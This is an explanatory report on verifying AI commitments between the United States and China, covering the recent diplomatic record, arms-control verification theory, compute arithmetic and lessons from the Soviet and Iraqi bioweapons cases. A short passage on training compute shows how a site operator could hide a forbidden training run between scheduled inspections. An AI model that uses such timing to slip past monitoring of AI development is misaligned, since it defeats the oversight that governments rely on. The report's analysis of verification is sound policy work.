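# Verifying claims about AI development in agreements between the United States and China

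## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what it means to verify it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments developed most of its methods to check promises to limit or give up nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. Since 2024 the United States and China have begun to make each other promises about artificial intelligence (AI). These promises are few and short, some exist only in officials' spoken remarks, and no published text provides a way to check any of them.

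The gap hardly matters for some of these promises, such as an agreement to hold a meeting, where each government can see whether the other attends. It matters a great deal for a promise that no machine will decide on a nuclear strike. It would matter just as much for claims that negotiators may want next: that a state has stopped AI work useful for biological weapons, that it trains no powerful model in secret, and that it uses its data centres only for the purposes it declares.

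### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official record starts in November 2023, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in San Francisco to open a government dialogue on AI, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the Geneva meeting as the first official bilateral dialogue on AI and its outcomes as modest.

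*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, attributes part of the trouble to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. This is an American account of who was at fault, and a Chinese participant might tell it differently. Designing a verifiable agreement requires people on both sides who can work out what to measure, and by this account only the United States had sent them.

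The only substantive promise came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI systems, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) points out that a Biden administration memorandum had already forbidden US forces to use AI to get around existing launch protocols a month earlier. The United States therefore made no new concession, but China changed its position, having previously resisted a public declaration. Little further cooperation followed for a year and a half (Malay Mail, 2026).

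### Beijing and Washington, 2026

AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reported the same agreement for the state newspaper China Daily. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet made a formal announcement, and that only informal remarks by Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed the agreement on the American side.

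The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report on Vice-Premier He Lifeng's meeting with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs therefore also lead on AI, which gives the dialogue powerful sponsors but makes it easy for either side to hold it back over an unrelated dispute.

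Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the fullest American text so far, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and according to the White House both leaders agreed to use it. Chinese officials have continued to say "AI". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and added that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing the technology. But Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House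 science office, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with his position, and Guo's preference for the United Nations does not show whether Beijing would want inspectors at all.

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have set up, but it is not a form of verification. Stan found no definition of an incident in the fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had made clear what notifications each side would have to send the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into websites in either country. Kyle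 Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo also notes that before either government can warn the other, it needs a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and the two governments then need a common threshold for sharing those reports. Even then, the channel would carry only what a government chose to send. If Washington heard nothing for a year, that could mean that no Chinese laboratory had an accident, that one did and hid it from Beijing, or that Beijing knew and didn't share it. Washington would need another source of evidence to tell which.

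### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 or 11 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news outlet. VOA had reported that the next round would probably take place around the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. It is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi met there on the 19th and Bessent was in the American party, so officials had the opportunity, but the news reports that followed cover what the presidents and Bessent said about AI without mentioning a session of the dialogue.

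Accounts differ on what the presidents agreed on AI in Shenzhen. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. This was a general proposal by one leader and did not mention weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but that phrase covers the whole relationship, not only AI.

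The American account is more specific, but it rests on one television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover an automatic gun on a ship that fires at an incoming missile, while the second might cover nothing short of starting a war. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which carries the Bloomberg report of the interview, leads with the narrower version.

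No written statement from the talks records the agreement, VOA reported the following week. The summit did produce a declaration on a related subject by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points: reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The fourth repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and commits the three countries to a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Lima sentence about human control would have fitted there, but the declaration does not include it.

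Trump also told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. At the APEC summit, Trump had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

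TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, or which operations count as major. "Major" would need to be defined first, because an inspector cannot look for violations without knowing what the rule forbids.

### How much detection is enough

In an agreement designed to be verified, the parties first define what they are limiting. Each then declares what it has and gathers evidence on whether the other's declaration is true and complete. Some of that evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, and require nobody's permission. Some comes from on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit with the host's consent. A few treaties also allow challenge inspections,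 which are short-notice inspections of sites that another party suspects. Other treaties have no system for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has banned a whole class of weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors.

The last step is a political judgment. An inspector can report that a room was locked or a record was missing, but governments decide whether that amounts to cheating and what to do about it.

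People who argue about verification often have different standards in mind. Some expect it to detect every violation. No arms control agreement has met that standard, and a critic who insists on it can reject any agreement. Others expect it to detect a *significant* violation in time for a state to respond. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, gave this second standard its best-known wording in 1988, when he said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to find out soon enough to deny that side the benefit.

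The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material, uses a version of the second standard. It tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. It inspects material that could quickly be put into a weapon more often than material that would need long processing.

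The time a violation takes to produce anything useful matters as much as the inspectors' skill. Suppose inspectors visit once a month, and each visit has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation under way. The chance that six visits all miss it is 0.7^6, or about 12 per cent, so half a year of inspections has about an 88 per cent chance of exposing it. That is a good system if the forbidden work takes two years to produce anything useful. If the work takes one month, the same inspections have only a 30 per cent chance of exposing it in that time.

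Nobody can yet supply the second half of that comparison for AI. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) illustrates this with "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors can estimate breakout time from known uranium stocks and enrichment plants and schedule their visits accordingly. No comparable science predicts how fast an AI system will improve or when it will acquire a dangerous ability. An AI agreement would therefore need a substitute for "significant", something countable that tends to precede dangerous abilities. The usual candidate is the amount of computation that goes into a model, discussed at the end of this section.

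### Why states refuse to open the door

More access makes violations easier to detect, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that it is also what usually prevents an agreement. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often get the same balance of power more cheaply by both arming less, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure its rival that it complies, and revealing that much can leave the state less secure. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base keeps its permitted ones.

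Their model is formal, but its core fits into one inequality. Call A the least access at which a rival would catch significant cheating in time. Call S the most access a state can grant without handing the rival secrets worth stealing or targets worth attacking. An agreement is possible only if

A ≤ S

When A is larger than S, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if both prefer the agreement to a race and intend to comply. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a violation, since a state that is complying may still have a lot of sensitive information to protect.

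Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on the great powers between the world wars, on the Cold War and on Iraq after 1991. Missile treaties show the same pressure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile silos and missile submarines, which each side could count by satellite. They did not limit the warheads inside the missiles, which inspectors would have had to check in person. By 1987 they had accepted resident inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in each country. So the gap between A and S can close, though here it took fifteen years and a change of leadership in Moscow.

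AI secrets are commercial as well as military. A trained model is a file of numbers that a visitor with enough access could copy. The methods that produced it may be worth more than the file, and a close inspection of a data centre would also show where its power and cooling are easiest to sabotage. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse accept that owners would object to chips that report detailed activity to a foreign regulator. They propose equipment that confirms compliance and reveals nothing else, which would lower A without changing S. They believe this is technically feasible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at the scale a treaty would require.

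The two governments may not want limits on AI, in which case even perfect inspection would change nothing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the thin results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because the United States leads and China is near enough to hope to catch up. But when Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too, in a remark quoted by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse. Verification would give a government that reasons this way a real option to pause, which it now lacks. Both views can be right at different times. A method of verification that nobody needs this year could become urgent after an accident, and it would take longer to design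 than a summit lasts.

### What an inspector would need to see to check the Lima pledge

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), asked which technologies make the problem worst. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, with both peaceful and military purposes, so dual use alone explains little. They looked at two variables. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Where that is hard, inspectors need deeper access, and A goes up. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and in military organisations. Where it is widely embedded, inspectors have to enter many places unrelated to the agreement, every visit exposes more, and S comes down. A missile silo poses little difficulty on either count because it has no civilian use. AI is difficult on both, since banks, universities and armies use the same chips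 and, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse put it, "computations do not leave physical traces".

The Lima pledge is a good test because it is narrow. It concerns one decision, in an organisation that has no civilian customers, so it should be an easy case on the second variable.

A missile launch follows a radar warning through a chain of steps: sensors detect something, analysts decide what it is, advisers set out options, a leader decides, and an authenticated order goes to a crew. AI may already help with the early steps, and the pledge does not forbid that. It forbids handing the decision itself to a machine. This is hard to verify because the computers, cables and consoles could be identical in a chain that complies and one that does not. The difference might be a few lines of software, or a setting that lets an order go out if nobody answers within four minutes.

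An inspector would therefore have to examine the software at every step from warning to launch, establish that no other path leads to the launch crew, and return often enough to notice changes. These checks would still not show whether a human really decides, because an officer with ninety seconds and one recommendation on the screen may approve whatever the machine proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council raised this worry about military AI generally, telling VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits fix which decisions humans must make. To judge whether a human decides, inspectors would need to watch exercises and read the orders that govern them.

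No nuclear power would allow this, because the inspector would learn the layout of its command system, which is the first thing an enemy would want to destroy in a surprise attack. So A is close to total access and S is close to none, even though both sides may well be keeping the pledge. Verification is harder still because the first outward sign of a violation could be the launch.

The pledge still has some value. Neither Xi nor Trump has any reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has reason to keep the promise whether or not the other can check. Officials could also exchange descriptions of their procedures, as Bessent's remark about human judgment seems to suggest. That would give each side a better idea of how the other thinks and some statements to compare with its own intelligence, but it would not be verification. The wider promise Bessent described after Shenzhen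 is even harder to verify, because it covers "any military decisions". Inspectors would need access to ships, drones and headquarters across both armed forces, rather than to one closed command system.

### Chips, training and the arithmetic of compute

Inspectors have more evidence to examine when a claim is about how companies and states build AI systems. A modern AI model gets its abilities in a training run, a long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well on its data. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both happen on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install in data centres by the tens of thousands. The chips are expensive and use a great deal of electricity, and few firms can make the best ones.

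Compute is the amount of calculation that a training run or an inference job uses. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For a training run the total is:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply, would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common measure, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" with the same computing power. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and a reasonable estimate is that 40 per cent of their capacity is used. That leaves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip and 4 × 10¹⁹ for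 all of them. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 million seconds.

Using fewer chips makes a training run take longer. With 10,000 chips the same run takes about 290 days, so a state that wants to hide a run can use a large site for a month or a small site for most of a year.

An outsider who knows the number and type of chips at a site, but not the share of capacity used, can still use the formula to set a ceiling on what the site computed, because that share cannot exceed one. For the site above, the ceiling is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the 29 days. Counting chips does not show whether the site used them for training or for inference for paying customers.

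The site in the example could complete twelve such runs in a year, so one forbidden run would take up about 8 per cent of its annual capacity. If an agreement allowed a visit every three months on fixed dates, the operator could start the run the day after one visit, finish it two months before the next, and have every chip serving customers again when the inspectors returned.

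## How the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes were found out

The Soviet Union and Iraq each ran a large biological weapons programme while denying that it had one. Both governments hid the work in buildings that could pass for vaccine institutes or animal-feed plants. Much of the equipment also had civilian uses, so seeing it did not prove a violation. Physical evidence such as illness, buildings and bulk purchases helped expose the programmes, as did people who had run them and later left and talked.

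### A weapons programme under civilian cover

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972. A year later it founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian work but secretly developed biological weapons. The armed forces also had their own biological sites, which no Western inspector has entered. The fullest public account of how outsiders investigated Biopreparat is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist and the only person to take part in all the inspection visits described below.

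Nobody outside Russia has been able to check how big the programme was. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked in the programme in the late 1980s. His figure is one insider's estimate, and Kelly noted in 2002 that there was still no full account of Biopreparat.

### The dispute over Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. By early 1980 Western newspapers were reporting an explosion at a secret military site and a thousand deaths. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, American analysts looked closely at their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring only after these reports appeared. They found possible corroboration that they had overlooked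 for months.

It didn't settle the matter even inside the US government. In a secret paper from a March 1980 file, since published as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a committee of intelligence agencies saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing them.

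Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The cover story was plausible because anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. Doctors can distinguish the two causes, because eating infected meat produces disease in the gut and inhaling spores produces it in the chest, but the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

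In April 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States to present their explanation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel 1988), written for the second-ranking US intelligence official, describes their first public session, at the National Academy of Sciences. The physicians reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal, 17 of the skin and none from inhalation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to visit the city where the outbreak occurred, was in the audience. He and three colleagues, among the best-informed independent scientists in the West, found this false account plausible but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies.

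The evidence about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian pathologists who had performed the autopsies published their findings in March 1993. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) explained that these findings showed the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and again in 1993, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they worked around the missing records. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They also read names off gravestones and interviewed relatives of 43 people on the list, chiefly to learn where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979.

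The researchers then put 66 patients on a map. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from the military microbiology site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the site. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, which began on Monday 2 April. Between that day and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind at the local airport blew along the line only on 2 April. This evidence identified the military site as the source and 2 April as the date of the release.

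People kept falling ill until mid-May, long after the wind had changed, but inhaled spores can lie dormant in the body for weeks. A greater limitation is that the map traces a leak but doesn't show what the site was for. Officials at the site said they had been developing a better vaccine. Alibek told the American television programme Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, but Western inspectors had still not entered the site when Frontline published his account.

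Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the region in 1979. In May 1992, before the scientists arrived, the press quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The official lie about Sverdlovsk had lasted thirteen years. Even then, the chairman of Yeltsin's committee on biological and chemical disarmament said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

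### What the defectors changed

By the mid-1980s, Kelly writes, Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of intelligence on the Soviet programme, but it did not lead their leaders to act. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to slides from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Pasechnik could explain what the buildings were for and who gave the orders, and Kelly judges that his testimony was needed to get senior policymakers' attention. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev.

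*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers that show how the Kremlin reacted. In December 1989 officials chose to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. The following month the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that the outbreak was under investigation. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down a day later.

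The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990, more than six months after Pasechnik's defection. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a history of the programme so selective that Hoffman concludes Soviet officials were lying to their own president. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons". Pasechnik had convinced London and Washington, but Moscow had not confessed. His defection still led to access to Biopreparat, because Gorbachev, under pressure, invited a joint team to visit.

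### The visits, and why they stopped

The team visited four institutes in January 1991, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. The two sides had spent months negotiating the length of visits, the boundaries of sites and the rules for recording, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another institute, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said a suspicious milling machine was for grinding salt.

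The visitors recognised many of these explanations as false because Pasechnik had told them what to expect. Alibek had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side. After defecting in the autumn of 1992, he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

In 1992, seventeen years after the BWC took effect, Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States concluded the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had stopped offensive research, and it promised access at any time to non-military biological sites. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visitors would be able to take samples, interview staff and make recordings. The three governments left military sites to working groups.

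British and American officials visited four Russian sites under the agreement, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994. At three of them they found signs of a weapons programme after 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings. Russia's definition of a site by its legal owner was a new obstacle. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, which the officials could visit only if they gave up a visit somewhere else.

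Russia insisted on return visits, which angered the American drug industry. In February 1994 a Russian team went to two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The company was worried about its trade secrets and let the team in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly doubted that the visits put any commercial secrets at risk, but the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of a draft inspection system for the BWC in 2001. The dispute showed that what a state can safely reveal depends on its companies as well as its military.

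No more visits took place after March 1994. At a meeting in London in April, the British and Americans gave confidential accounts of their own former weapons programmes, but the Russians gave none. The Russians gave a presentation in Moscow that autumn (in September, according to a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament, or October, according to Kelly), but it fell well short of what the other two expected. Russia would not open its military sites, and the three countries could not agree on access to sites elsewhere. Britain and the United States also had other business with Russia that looked easier to settle. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American Secretary of State never answered.

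Kelly thought the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered, though they had not produced a "smoking gun". Both defectors came from Biopreparat, which Kelly considered to be at the edge of the programme. No comparable witness had come from the programme's military core, which Kelly described in 2002 as still concealed.

### Iraq and the missing growth medium

Inspectors in Iraq had far more power. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations (UN) Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to see that it did. UNSCOM could inspect without notice, fly surveillance aircraft and install cameras. Economic sanctions also gave Iraq a reason to satisfy the inspectors. Iraq nevertheless maintained for four years that its biological work had consisted of ten people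 who wrote ten research papers.

UNSCOM broke this story largely with purchase records. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient called growth medium, which hospitals need in small amounts for diagnosis and a weapons plant needs in bulk. In the autumn of 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for growth medium and equipment. The method resembles a shop's stocktaking:

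unexplained quantity = quantity acquired − documented legitimate use − quantity still in store

According to the commission's United Nations report of April 1995, Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 and said that it was for hospitals. By Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for five years at most, in which time the hospitals could have used about one tonne. Inspectors found some 22 tonnes still in storage, and Iraq could not document a legitimate use for the other 17 tonnes or so.

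Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake and said it had distributed the missing growth medium to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war. This would mean that Iraq had sent the medium only to regions where riots later broke out. The medium spoils quickly once opened, and hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but this medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The health ministry had also kept buying its usual small packages. When inspectors asked for paperwork, Iraq produced documents that it later admitted it had "recreated".

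The design of Al Hakam, a large plant built in great secrecy, was also suspicious. Iraq said the plant had only ever been meant to make animal feed, but it had costly safety features that a feed plant does not need. Inspectors had visited the plant and monitored it with cameras, but they could not establish its original purpose from the building alone. A potential foreign supplier also told them that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains, which Iraq flatly denied. UNSCOM had not found any biological weapons, but it told the Security Council that it saw a high risk that Iraq had produced biological agents for weapons.

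### July and August 1995

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August officials directed the inspectors to a farm that they said was Kamel's, where a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme.

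The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives this sequence, in which Iraq's first admission came five weeks before Kamel left. This contradicts the common account that the defector exposed everything. Kelly himself wrote that Iraq, like the Soviet Union, wholly denied its programme until a significant defector came forward. Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, and its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological question if the prospects for that looked good, but the missing medium was an obstacle. The accounting therefore gets much of the credit for the July admission, though only because Iraq faced continued sanctions if its explanation failed.

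Kamel's departure led Iraq to admit to the weapons before he had told the UN anything. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the head of UNSCOM first questioned him in Amman on the evening of 22 August, which was five days after Iraq's second confession. Iraqi leaders apparently assumed that he would reveal what he knew, and chose to confess first and blame him for the concealment.

### Suspicion after the weapons were gone

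Inspectors now had to find out what had become of the weapons. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed them in 1991, on a spoken order whose date nobody could remember. It showed inspectors where it claimed to have blown up the warheads, then changed its story. Earlier, it had falsely declared 89 missiles destroyed, when the true number was 83, to hide its production of missile engines.

Stocktaking could not resolve this. The commission said in a 1999 United Nations report that it could not present a biological material balance because it had no firm figure for either side of the balance. Even the import total was uncertain. *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, from The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, puts imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes, which would raise the unexplained amount from 17 tonnes to 20.

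UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, and inspections resumed only in November 2002, under a successor body. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but could have made 25,000, and had not accounted for it. He also described mobile weapons laboratories, relying mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented them. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month.

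The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent. It found no stockpile, though it too lacked the records to prove that everything had been destroyed. Kamel had told the UN team in Amman in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Governments gave that claim less weight than his account of what Iraq had hidden, which they believed.

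A material balance can show that something is missing, but not whether the owner hid it, used it or poured it away. In 1995 the gap in Iraq's accounts was evidence of a real weapons programme. The gaps that remained by 2003 existed because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret and kept poor records, though to outsiders they looked much the same as the earlier one. Iraq could have avoided this ambiguity by destroying the weapons in front of inspectors, but that would have meant admitting that it had them.

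### A soil sample in Sudan

On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. American officials said that a soil sample, which an agent had secretly collected near the plant, contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also alleged financial links between the factory and Osama bin Laden. Whether the Americans had identified the plant correctly remains in dispute. The strike was deliberate and the allegation concerned a chemical weapon, although a recent commentary from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, describes it as an inadvertent strike on a plant suspected of making biological weapons.

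The case rested heavily on that one sample. Even if the laboratory was right, a trace in the soil outside a factory does not show that the chemical was made inside, and outsiders could not check where the agent had dug or who had handled the sample since. American officials had at first said they knew of no commercial medicines from the plant, although it supplied a large share of Sudan's. A chemist working for the factory's owner later took samples from the ruins and found no trace of EMPTA. Sudan asked the UN to send investigators, but the US government opposed the request. In 1999 it released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court, but it did not withdraw the allegation.

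## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

At the end of 2024 the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had 186 member states, including the United States and China. Members meet in Geneva every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years, but no organisation checks whether they comply.

The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory when the convention was negotiated. Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them too unreliable to add much to a nuclear arsenal. If the weapons had little military value, a Soviet violation would not be "significant" in the sense Nitze later gave the word, so the United States could accept a treaty it had no way to check. The secret Soviet programme was large enough to make that reasoning look careless.

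### A ban on purposes

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The treaty lists no forbidden organisms or machines. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

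A list of banned organisms would have gone out of date and got in the way of medicine. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, including any that a biological AI model helps to design. But an inspector who finds a dangerous organism still has to establish why it is there. Quantity can help to show purpose, as it did with Iraq's growth medium, because no hospital needs tonnes of it. It helps much less at the research stage, when there may be only a few test tubes to find. Article I does not mention research, so people can also argue about when research becomes "development".

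Even with the help of large intelligence services, the US State Department (2025) says in its annual report on arms control compliance that it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted public health research, drug production and biodefence from work that the treaty would prohibit. Biodefence is the hardest to distinguish because a state that wants to protect its soldiers from a weapon has a reason to study it.

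### Declarations, consultations and the veto

Members have exchanged annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, since 1987. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The commitment to fill them in is political, not legal. According to the State Department, just over 110 members submitted declarations in 2024, so about two in five sent nothing. Nobody is responsible for checking the declarations that are submitted. Russia has regularly reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

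A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can request consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then start an investigation, and all members have promised to cooperate with it. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

Russia used both of the convention's complaint procedures in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American government said the laboratories did public health work. A consultative meeting in Geneva in September ended without agreement. In November the Security Council voted on a Russian proposal for an investigation, the first use of Article VI. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal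 failed, and the vote could not show whether the accusation was true.

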